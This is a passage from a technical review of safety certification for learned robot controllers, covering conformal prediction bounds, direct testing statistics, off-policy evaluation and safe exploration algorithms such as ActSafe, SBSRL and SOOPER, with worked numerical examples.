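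In models that predict compressed codes for images, disagreement between the networks can fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated tasks with five training runs each. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon dropped to its usual level, while the predicted body positions kept moving away from the true ones. The model seemed to pull its predictions towards familiar codes, where the networks agree. It also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

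Disagreement can also fail to rank predictions by their error. In another family of image-based models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error when the actions resembled those of a policy for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. A planner can still use disagreement to avoid unfamiliar routes, but a certificate requires an error bound in millimetres.

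### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gets such a bound from the model's errors on new data. It treats the model as a black box, so it works equally well for a network, an ensemble or a guess. In the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, the builders keep some data out of training. Suppose a network predicts where the robot will stop when it brakes:

1. The builders train the network and then stop changing it.
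2. They carry out n new braking runs, the calibration set. Each run gets a score, here the distance between the predicted and actual stopping points. With n = 9, the sorted scores are 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14, 18 and 31 millimetres.
3. They choose a miscoverage rate α, the allowed probability that the next score exceeds the bound. Here it is 20%.
4. They compute the rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8.
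5. The eighth-smallest score is the bound q, which is 18 millimetres. For the next run, the band is the prediction ± 18 millimetres.

The proof requires the ten scores, nine old and one new, to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it cannot exceed q.

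For α = 10%, the rank is 9 and the bound is 31 millimetres. For α = 5%, the rank is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method gives no finite bound. A 95% band needs at least 19 calibration runs, and a 99.9% band needs at least 999.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) specifies that the guarantee's probability of 1 − α is taken over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new data point, so the guarantee is an average over both.

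First, the coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets. A set of nine runs can, by chance, contain only small errors. If the runs are independent, a band computed this way from nine runs has a 7% chance of covering less than 60% of later runs. With 999 calibration runs, the true coverage would be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80% for 95% of calibration sets.

The builders can instead ask for a band that covers most new runs with a stated confidence. A band set by the largest of nine calibration scores covers at least 72% of new runs with 95% confidence. The 95% is the probability, over the random choice of calibration runs, that the band achieves this coverage, and it plays the same role as 1 − δ in earlier sections. Ordinary split conformal prediction combines the randomness in the calibration runs and in the new run into a single error rate, α.

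Second, the guarantee holds on average across situations. Suppose one braking run in ten takes place on a smooth strip beside the ledge. The band could be wrong on all of those runs and right on 89% of the others, and still have 80% coverage overall. A well-calibrated model, in the sense used for Gaussian processes, would also need a valid error bound on the strip.

### When the policy changes

If the agent then learns that braking on the strip saves time, it will brake there in every run, and the coverage will fall from 80% to zero, even though the floor and the network have not changed. The calibration runs were collected under the old policy, which braked on the strip less often, so their scores are no longer exchangeable with the scores under the new policy.

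This happens whenever a policy learns from the model, and sometimes when a controller only becomes more careful. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), a controller computes a safety margin from data on how other agents move around it. The margin changes the controller's behavior, the other agents react, and the data used to compute the margin no longer describe how they move.

Steps within a run also depend on one another, since slippery conditions, for example, can affect all of them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole trajectories. A simple way to do this is to score each run by its largest error at any step, so that one bound covers every step of a new run at once. The alternative is to divide α among the steps. With 50 steps and α = 10%, each step gets 0.2%, which requires at least 499 calibration runs, whereas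 the largest-error score requires only nine.

Because errors usually grow with the horizon, a single bound for all steps can be far too wide for the early ones. The builders can multiply each step's error by a weight before taking the largest. They have to choose the weights on separate runs so that the calibration scores remain exchangeable with the new run's score.

Recalibrating for each policy solves the main problem, but the agent has to run the new policy to collect the data before that policy has a valid bound. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the old bound for these runs. If q is valid for the present policy, the next one uses q + M, where M is an upper limit on how much the scores can change between the two policies. With q = 18 millimetres and M = 5 millimetres, the robot plans with a bound of 23 millimetres until new runs provide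 a better one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of offset and derives M from an assumed bound on how much a change of policy can alter a run. That assumed bound, like a Lipschitz constant, has to come from knowledge of the system.

Some methods recalibrate repeatedly until the policy and its data jointly converge. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that proving this convergence does not guarantee coverage after each intermediate update.

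Another approach reuses the old runs but gives more weight to those that the new policy is more likely to produce. The weight is the density ratio, the probability of a run under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate, especially with many variables, and that this has held back practical use. Its method starts from a policy known to be safe and caps the ratio at an upper bound that the builders choose rather than estimate.

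### Adaptive bounds and averages over time

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, gives up exchangeability altogether. It adjusts the bound after every step. In the version described in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), the rule is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α),

where e_t is 1 if the error at step t exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 5 millimetres, the bound rises by 4.5 millimetres after each miss and falls by 0.5 after each success.

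The proof sums the adjustments over T steps, which gives q_{T+1} − q₁ = η × (number of misses − αT). If no error can exceed B, the bound stays between roughly zero and B, because it always misses below zero and never misses above B. The fraction of misses therefore differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). For B = 50 millimetres and T = 1,000, this is 1.1 percentage points, so the bound fails in at most 11.1% of steps, regardless of the policy or the floor.

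This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of data, but it limits only the fraction of steps with a miss. A useless method could meet the same target by giving an infinitely wide band on nine of every ten steps and an empty band on the tenth. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) states that the long-run guarantee does not describe coverage at a single step. In 1,000 steps, the robot could have 100 misses, all next to the ledge, where one may be enough to cause a fall. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) argues that a method should limit the cost of violations as well as their frequency.

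*When World Models Lie* (2026) combines the adaptive rule with calibration on whole trajectories. Its theorem limits, with high probability, the fraction of steps in a single new run that fall outside the bound, if that run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. This is more informative than an average over an endless series, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound holds at every step.

The rescaling that the four-legged robot's model needed is close to split conformal prediction, with a separate factor for each horizon. When Singh fitted the factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, the share of errors within one standard deviation came close to the correct 68%. But only 84% of errors in 100-step predictions were within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because very large errors were too common. When models were tested on episodes left out of their training, the factors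 gave acceptable coverage in 72 of 180 checks. Ten episodes are too few to calibrate the rare large errors that matter most for safety.

### Conformal bounds with reachable sets

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectory-level bounds to certify policies based on neural networks. The network predicts the whole run from its starting state, and the conformal bound for each step turns the predicted state into a set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the run is safe as long as it stays within the bounds. Because the calibration compares complete predictions with complete runs, the bounds already account for how errors grow, and the method needs no Lipschitz constant.

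Their algorithm, ReCORS, trains the policy to earn reward and to keep the predicted sets safe and small, and lengthens the horizon as training succeeds. The researchers compared it with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO) in seven simulated settings and applied the same check to every policy.

| Setting | Safety requirement | Certified safety |
|---|---|---|
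| Pole on a cart | Pole nearly upright, cart within 2.4 m of the centre | ReCORS: at least 50 steps. Others: nothing useful beyond 20 |
| Lane following | Car within 0.7 m of the lane's centre and 45° of its direction | ReCORS ahead |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | Limits on position and tilt, no collisions | RESPO and CRPO also reach long horizons, but hardly move |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | Limits on position and tilt, no collisions | RESPO and CRPO also reach long horizons, but hardly move |
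| Quadrotor with moving obstacles | At least 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle | ReCORS ahead of all but RESPO, which hardly moves |
| Car driving to a goal | No contact with hazards or fragile objects | ReCORS ahead |
| Running robot | Speed below a limit | ReCORS ahead, but PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO earn more reward |

For the cart, 50 steps are 2.5 seconds. The certified probability of safety over that time is also modest. The researchers set α to 10% for the whole trajectory, calibrated on 1,000 runs and checked the predicted sets for 2,000 further starting states. If a fraction v of these N starting states passes, the theorem certifies a safety probability of

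(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

With δ = 5%, this is only about 83% even if every starting state passes, so the certificate allows a failure in about one run in six.

The theorem also assumes that the conformal bound holds with probability 1 − α from every individual starting state, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The average guarantee is enough if we add the probabilities of failure instead of multiplying the probabilities of success. A run can fail only if it leaves its bounds, with probability at most 10%, or if its predicted sets are unsafe, with probability at most 3% when all 2,000 starting states pass and the sample is not misleading. Allowing another 5% for a misleading sample gives a lower bound of 82% on the probability of safety, almost the same as before.

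A policy that fails the check may still be safe. The other algorithms did not train their policies to be easy to predict, so some of their horizons may be short because the bounds are wide. But in runs much longer than Ma and colleagues could certify, the ReCORS policies also had very few violations, and every algorithm that earned more reward had poor safety.

### A fast filter for control-affine systems

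In many machines, each extra unit of motor force changes the next state by the same amount, for a given current state. Engineers call such systems control-affine and write them as next state = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the current state and u is the control input. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this structure into the learned model.

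The model approximates a Gaussian process with 100 fixed random features, so it stays fast however much data it uses. Such approximations tend to understate uncertainty, so the method replaces the model's uncertainty with an adaptive conformal bound. The bound covers the error in a single number, the predicted value of a barrier condition, rather than the error in the whole next state. At every step, an optimization program chooses the input closest to the planner's proposal that still meets the barrier condition with the bound as an extra margin. Because the model is linear in the input u, solving this program took about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 milliseconds for a model without that structure.

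The researchers tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated quadrotor. The controller started with wrong values for the machines' physical properties, and the quadrotor also faced wind. They set α to 2% and repeated each experiment 100 times, counting a repetition as safe only if the system stayed safe in every training episode.

| Method | Cart, safe repetitions | Quadrotor, safe repetitions |
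|---|---|---|
| LC³, which has no safety constraint | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier without the conformal margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier with the conformal margin | 100% | 98% |

The margin matters, since the barrier alone usually failed, though often by very little. But the guarantee is weaker than these results because it applies to one step at a time, not over a whole horizon. Even if the chance of a miss were at most 2% at every step, adding these chances would give a bound of 100% on the chance of at least one miss in 50 steps. The proof also treats the adaptive method's long-run average as a probability for each step, but the adaptive rule does not guarantee such a probability. The evidence for safety over whole episodes therefore comes from the 100 repetitions.

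### Testing the policy itself

Those repetitions test the policy directly, so no model is needed to interpret the results. The calculation that bounded the slip probability after repeated moves without a slip also applies to whole runs. After n independent runs without a failure, the policy's failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Complete runs | Failures | Upper limit on the failure probability, 95% confidence |
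|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% |

The 100 safe repetitions with the cart are compatible with a failure probability of up to 3%, and the 98 safe repetitions with the quadrotor are compatible with one of up to 6.2%, so neither result confirms the target of 2%.

A direct test requires that the runs are independent, that they start and proceed under the same conditions as later use, that the builders can recognise a failure, and that they fix the policy and the number of runs beforehand. It does not require the Markov property, smooth dynamics, a norm bound or a known set of possible transitions. The test includes every interaction between the parts of the system, even those the builders did not think of. A longer horizon only increases the time each run takes.

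The 83% figure for ReCORS looks weak compared with direct testing. ReCORS's calibration needs 1,000 runs of the finished policy. If none of those runs failed, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3%, without any network, bound or reachable set. Unlike direct testing, the conformal check assesses a particular starting state before the run begins, so an operator can decide not to start there.

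Direct tests need more runs when they are used to choose among policies. If the builders test 1,000 candidates and keep one that never failed, they have to allow for the chance that a bad policy passed by chance. Dividing δ by 1,000 raises the limit on the failure probability from 3/n to 9.9/n, and each candidate needs its own n runs. A confidence set of transition models covers all the candidates with the same data.

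Scenario methods deal with a related case, in which the builders use the sampled runs themselves to adjust the design. They treat each of N runs as a constraint and choose the best settings that satisfy all but k of them. If the problem is convex and has d adjustable numbers, the probability that a new run violates its constraint is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, once

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

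The sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one adjustable number and no violations, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives the 3/n rule again. With ten adjustable numbers and 1,000 runs, the 95% limit rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. A neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers, and its training is not convex, so the builders have to freeze it and test it on new runs.

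*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses such limits to guide training. The method fits a strict and a lenient boundary around the states where the policy seems safe, then trains the policy further from starting states that lead into the region between the two boundaries. With 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence, this lowered the upper limit on the violation probability from 41% to 18% for a simulated four-legged robot and from 48% to 15% for a pole on a cart. The same amount of further ordinary training gave limits of 45% and 43%.

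These figures come from a simplified formula that can understate the risk. With one adjustable number and no violations, it gives a limit of zero for any number of runs, which no finite test can justify. A certificate should therefore use the full condition.

### Reusing another policy's runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how often a new policy would fail, without running it, from recorded runs of an old policy. The basic method weights each recorded run by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one, which is the same density ratio that weighted conformal prediction uses. The dynamics are the same under both policies, so their probabilities cancel out and only the policies' action probabilities remain. The method therefore doesn't require a transition model.

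But the ratios multiply from step to step. Suppose the platform has two lanes, one beside the ledge and one along the wall, and the old policy picks one at random, with equal probability, before each of ten moves. The new policy always takes the lane beside the ledge. A recorded run that took that lane on all ten moves gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other run gets a weight of zero. Out of 3,000 recorded runs, only about three have a nonzero weight. Even if none of them ended in a fall, we could conclude only that the new policy's failure probability is below 63%.

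If the old policy had never taken the lane beside the ledge, the records would contain no evidence about it. Combining the weights with a learned model can make the estimates less noisy, but the model's predictions about that lane would be guesses.

### When a model saves data

A transition model can give a much tighter bound from the same records. The 3,000 runs contain about 15,000 moves beside the ledge. If the robot never slipped and the slip probability is the same for every such move, then with 95% confidence that probability is below 0.02% and the new policy falls in less than 0.2% of runs. Because the model assumes that a move's outcome depends only on the current state and action, it can use moves from runs that the weighting method discards.

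However, using a model does not always save data. In the original example, 3,000 separate moves without a slip certified that the chance of a slip in a ten-move run was at most 1%. Testing 300 complete runs without a slip would take the same number of moves and give the same bound, without assuming that all moves are alike. If the builders can test only one fixed policy, and can test it under the conditions of use, testing complete runs is at least as good in this example and requires fewer assumptions.

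This approach reduces testing most when a failure requires several rare events and the builders can measure each one separately. Suppose the robot falls only if a wheel slips and an emergency brake then fails, and each of these has a probability of at most 1% per run. To show both limits with 95% confidence overall, the builders need 368 runs without a slip and 368 brake tests without a failure. Multiplying the two limits gives a failure probability of at most 0.01%. Showing that limit directly, with the same confidence, would take about 30,000 complete runs without a fall.

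The multiplication is valid only if the brake works as well after a slip as it did in its own tests. If oil on the floor causes both failures, the true probability of a fall could be close to 1%, a hundred times the certified limit. All 736 separate tests could pass even if the failures are linked in this way, whereas complete runs on the oily floor would include the effect of that link.

Direct tests must expose the robot to the hazard to show that it is safe. If a policy makes the robot fall in 1% of runs, a test of 300 runs will produce three falls on average, and the builders will learn that the policy is unsafe only after a fall. With a model, they can reject a policy before its first run, provided they can safely collect the data for the model.

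## Collecting data safely while the model is still poor

The builders need data about a new route to certify it, but they can't safely collect those data on the real platform until the route is certified. Most methods get around this by starting with a policy that the builders already know is safe. The agent runs this policy, uses the data to shrink the confidence set, and looks for other policies that are safe under every model left in the set. It then runs one of those policies to get data about less familiar behaviour, and repeats the process.

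### Where the first safe policy comes from

The initial policy doesn't have to be good at its task. For example, the robot could cross to the wall and creep along it. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) suggests taking such policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

A policy that is safe in a simulator can be certified safe in reality only if the builders can bound how far the two differ. Vignola and colleagues explicitly assume that the builders have a prior model and a bound B on the RKHS norm of its error, and that at least one policy stays below the cost limit, with some margin, under every model that B allows. Suppose the simulator predicts a drift of 1 millimetre per move, its error is at most 3 millimetres per move, and there is no random noise. The robot then drifts at most 4 centimetres in ten moves, so a route half a metre from the ledge is known to be safe before any testing.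 If the builders set B too low, the certificate is invalid even for the first run.

An initial policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit also lets the agent try untested policies. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1 per ten-move run, and the wall policy has an expected cost of 0.2. Each move has a cost of at most 1, so an untested policy has a cost of at most 10 per run. If the agent picks the untested policy at random in 8% of runs and uses the wall policy in the rest, the expected cost is at most 0.984, within the limit. That may be acceptable if a cost of 1 represents a scraped wheel. If it represents a fall and the limit is 0.01, the agent can use the untested policy in at most 1% of runs, but the robot may fall in every one of those runs.

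### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this idea into an algorithm for finite systems. The agent makes K runs of H steps without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. It does know a policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit τ. Before each run, the algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following:

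1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from the earlier runs. For each action in each state at each step, it computes a margin β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of tries and Z is a logarithmic term that grows as δ shrinks.
2. It adds a large multiple of β to each estimated reward, which makes unfamiliar actions look attractive.
3. It adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost, where S is the number of states. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The HS covers errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the S next states could lead to up to H in later costs.
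4. If the inflated cost of π₀ is still at least (τ + c₀)/2, the agent runs π₀ again.
5. Otherwise, the agent runs the policy with the highest inflated reward among those with an inflated cost of at most τ. A linear program finds this policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most τ. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on K, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy is at most about H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀), where A is the number of actions. This bound grows with √K, so the bound on the average loss per run falls as the number of runs increases. In several earlier algorithms, the bound on the total violation of the cost limit also grew with √K.

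The guarantee can require a very long wait. Suppose the robot has 11 states (its ten cells and "fallen"), three actions and ten moves per run. The limit is 1, and π₀ has no cost and always visits the same cells in the same order. With δ = 5% and a billion planned runs, the agent has to repeat π₀ about 170 million times before it may try anything else. At one run per minute, that would take more than 300 years. Halving the gap between c₀ and τ would make the wait four times as long. These margins are chosen so that the proof holds for every possible system, and tighter intervals could shorten the wait considerably.

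*DOPE* (2021) adds a second kind of optimism. Its algorithm searches for a policy and a transition model together, and it may use whichever model in the confidence set makes the policy look best. The cost constraint uses the same model, so the inflated costs have to outweigh any advantage the model gives there. At first the margins can be so large that no combination of policy and model meets the constraint, so the agent begins by using its safe baseline policy for a number of runs derived from the theory.

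"Zero violation" again refers only to expected cost, and the guarantee requires knowing a safe policy. If the builders know that a policy with cost c₀ exists but not which one it is, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues can keep the total violation below a constant, however many runs the agent makes. Cautious runs can offset risky ones in this total, so a policy 0.5 below the limit cancels one 0.5 above it.

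### Practising on similar states

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* introduces an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) with the example of a tightrope walker, who can practise on a low wire before crossing between two buildings. The floor-level copy of the ledge works the same way, since a slip on the copy corresponds to a fall from the platform.

The user gives ASE a rule that matches the outcomes of one action with those of another, and an upper limit Δ on the L1 distance between the two actions' outcome probabilities. ASE can then use data from one action to build a confidence set for the other's outcome probabilities, widened by Δ. The user also supplies an initial safe set of states and actions, within which the agent can always move from any state to any other.

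ASE is designed never to take a dangerous action, however long it runs, which requires showing that a fall is impossible, not just rare. This again requires a known minimum probability for any transition that can happen at all. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and Δ is 0.0025. If the agent makes about 750 moves on the copy without slipping, we can be 95% confident that the slip probability there is below 0.004. The slip probability on the ledge is then at most Δ higher, or below 0.0065. Since a possible slip would have a probability of at least 0.01, the slip probability on the ledge must be zero.

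For a new state to count as safe, some policy must also return the agent from it to the initial safe set with probability 1 and without danger. Otherwise the agent could enter a safe area and be unable to leave it. To guarantee that learning succeeds, the paper assumes that every unfamiliar action on such a return path has a close match in the current safe set, with Δ no more than a quarter of the minimum probability. A real platform may not provide such close matches.

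To avoid testing every action, ASE first plans the best route to the goal under the most favourable plausible model. It then tries mainly the actions that could show whether this route is safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never takes a dangerous action and behaves clearly worse than the best safe policy on only a bounded number of steps.

The experiments used a simple platform game and a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells. Three standard exploration algorithms entered unsafe states in both. MBIE entered an average of 85 in the grid and 83 in the game, R-Max entered 5,016 and 542, and ε-greedy entered 915 and 768. ASE and the other algorithms restricted to the certified set entered none, and ASE took far fewer poor steps than the others in that group. The experiments tested the finite algorithm itself, with no neural network, but with a correct similarity rule supplied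 in advance.

### Growing a set of safe policies

ActSafe applies the same approach to continuous systems, but keeps a set of safe policies instead of safe states. It assumes Gaussian noise, Lipschitz continuous dynamics and costs, and a known RKHS norm bound. Under these assumptions, the Gaussian process band μ ± βσ gives a confidence set after each run. ActSafe keeps only the models that lie inside every band so far, called the plausible models.

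For each policy π′ already known to be safe, the algorithm finds its highest expected cost under any plausible model, P(π′). It adds a new policy π to the safe set if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

for some such π′. Here d is the cost limit and D bounds how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from π′ to π. It grows with the difference between the two policies' actions and with the square of the horizon, and it shrinks as the noise gets stronger.

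Suppose a run has ten moves, each with a cost of at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, and changing a steering command by 1 millimetre moves the robot's next position by 1 millimetre. Counting only the effect on later positions, a change of x millimetres in every command adds 10x to D. If d is 1 and P(π′) is 0.4, the new policy can differ by at most 0.06 millimetres per move. If more data lower P(π′) to 0.1, the limit rises to 0.09 millimetres. The safe set therefore grows in small steps, because the worst case for familiar policies improves.

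An agent that only pursued reward might never collect the necessary data. Suppose the best certified policy stays near the wall, while a better route runs closer to the ledge. To certify that route, the robot must visit the edge of its safe region, where the immediate reward may be lower. ActSafe therefore ignores reward at first. In each run it chooses the safe policy with the largest total uncertainty σ along its predicted path, again under the most favourable plausible model. After a set number of runs, it switches to maximising reward.

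As and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy run by the idealised algorithm meets the limit on expected cost. After enough runs, its policy is also nearly the best that the algorithm could reach by repeatedly expanding from the initial set. The required number of runs has the sixth power of the horizon as a factor, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by at least 64.

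The full algorithm is hard to carry out in a continuous system, so the practical versions approximate the search for the worst model. The version closest to the theory used Gaussian processes to explore a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten runs each, and incurred no safety cost during learning. OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints, and a version that relied on the average prediction both violated the requirements, but ended with higher rewards.

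The other version learns from camera images with an ensemble of neural networks and has no proof. Its agent first collects data for 200,000 steps in which safety violations do not count. On simulated navigation tasks, each repeated ten times, it then had far fewer violations than three comparison algorithms, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, it did much better than a version that only pursued reward, and it exceeded the cost limit once. A robot that had to learn on the platform from its first step could not use this version, because nothing would protect it during those 200,000 steps.

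### Checking a finite number of sampled models

Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), by Vignola and colleagues, draws M random functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts and requires the policy to be safe under each of them, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model. The method works if at least one sampled model is close to the true dynamics.

Let ζ be the largest acceptable difference between that sample and the true dynamics, in any state and for any action. For a system with n state variables, a single sample is this close with probability at least

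p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

The term φ(ζ) comes from the probability that a random function centred on zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere, which is exp(−φ(ζ)). The B²/2 allows for the distance between the true dynamics and the prior model. The probability that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)^M, and this is no more than δ if

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

The calculation is the same as for a slip that has never occurred, except that the builders now want the rare event to happen at least once. The table shows how fast the number grows for δ = 5%. It leaves out the term φ(ζ), which can only increase the number.

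| Norm bound B | Samples for one state variable | Samples for four state variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 270 | 200 million |
| 5 | 800,000 | 1.6 × 10²² |

The close sample still differs slightly from reality, so SBSRL lowers the cost limit by ζ√n T²C/σ, where ζ is the largest error allowed in the sample, n is the number of state variables, T is the horizon, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a ten-step run with one state variable, noise of 10 millimetres and costs of at most 1 per step, lowering the limit by 0.1 is enough only if the sample is accurate to within 0.01 millimetres everywhere. Allowing a larger ζ reduces the number of samples needed but lowers the cost limit further.

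As data arrive, the algorithm clips each sampled function to keep it inside the current confidence band. If the bands are valid, clipping never moves a sample farther from the true dynamics, so the sample that was close to them stays close. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs then meets the limit on expected cost.

SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. The agent maximises reward among the safe policies whose predicted paths meet a minimum level of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy meets the minimum, the model is accurate for all of them, so the agent stops exploring and chooses the most rewarding one.

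In practice, Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough. Their Gaussian process experiments used 30, chosen to match the amount of computation ActSafe needs. On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, each repeated five times, SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and never violated the limit. A version that checked only the average prediction violated the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that ignored reward while exploring for the first three or five runs.

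The safety theorem does not cover these main runs, both because of the number of samples and because the program drew a new random prediction at every step. The proof requires complete functions that stay the same throughout a run. In a separate test, the variant closest to the proof kept the same functions throughout learning. It earned similar rewards and also had no violations. A variant that drew new functions before each run had small violations on the cart task, averaging at most 0.03 against a limit of 1.5.

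For larger systems, SBSRL uses five neural networks in place of the sampled functions, and the researchers state that the theorems do not apply to this version. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 real transitions. The agent then made 75 runs in each of three repetitions, earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

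The limit here applied to the energy lost in collisions and allowed light contact with the tyres. The reported values are also averages over the three repetitions, which could hide a large loss in a single run. The simulated experiments covered five tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs of the whole learning process for each task. SBSRL stayed within the limits throughout, while MBPO, a similar algorithm without safety constraints, exceeded them on some tasks.

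### Handing control back to the initial policy

ActSafe and SBSRL approve a whole policy before a run begins. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent start a run with an uncertified policy and switch to the initial policy partway through if necessary. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the initial policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the initial policy takes over.

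Suppose the limit on total cost is 1 and the run has accumulated 0.3. If the proposed action followed by the initial policy could add 0.5, the agent may continue. Once the total reaches 0.6, the same estimate would bring it to 1.1, so the initial policy has to act. The estimate includes a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty, so the program doesn't have to search for the worst model. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the initial policy takes over less often.

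The agent trains in its learned model, where a run ends whenever the initial policy would take over in the real environment. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the initial policy would earn from that point, so it has a reason to avoid ending the run when it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore, so there is no separate exploration phase without reward.

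Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every run with probability at least 1 − δ. They also bound the total reward lost over all runs, whereas the ActSafe theorem bounds only the loss of the final policy. The proof assumes a well-calibrated model with known Lipschitz constants and a known norm bound. It also assumes that, from every state, the initial policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. The agent may hand control to the initial policy in states that policy would never have entered, such as at high speed near an obstacle, so it is not enough for the initial policy to be safe near the starting point.

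All the experiments used neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of them. The researchers trained an initial policy under altered dynamics on five simulated tasks, then let the agent learn under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, each repeated five times. It earned at least as much reward as any of the three comparison algorithms (SAILR, CRPO and Primal-Dual) that also stayed within the limit. The same was true when the agent saw only camera images of a cart with a pole, and when its initial policy came from two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator.

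The researchers also used the race car, this time with an initial policy from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the initial one, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that the approach can work on a fast machine, but not good evidence that its failure probability is small.

### Shields that change with the model

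Brorholt and colleagues try to reduce violations without an initial safe policy. Their method assumes knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. As the agent learns, it periodically updates an interval MDP and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95% under the worst model in the intervals. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest available.

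They compared three ways to estimate the transition probabilities:

- **MAP** gives a single estimate for each probability, smoothed by a prior.
- **PAC** uses Hoeffding intervals and divides δ among the transitions.
- **LUI** starts with a prior interval and updates its ends with a simple formula as data arrive.

All three approach the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition often enough, but only PAC has a statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data. That guarantee covers only a single estimate, because the method does not divide δ among the repeated updates. PAC also needs the most data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide for any action to reach the 95% threshold. The experiments used LUI by default, so most of the results come from a version without a statistical guarantee.

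The tests covered five small simulated environments, with 100 repetitions for each setting. In most environments, the agent had about as many violations during training as one whose shield knew the true probabilities. An agent without a shield was generally less safe, even though it received a penalty for violations.

The results depended strongly on how far ahead the shield looked. In the Crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a risk at every step. In Gravity, it collects rewards near a well that can pull it in. The table shows the final policies with LUI.

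| Steps ahead | Crossroads, unsafe runs | Crossroads, reward | Gravity, unsafe runs | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
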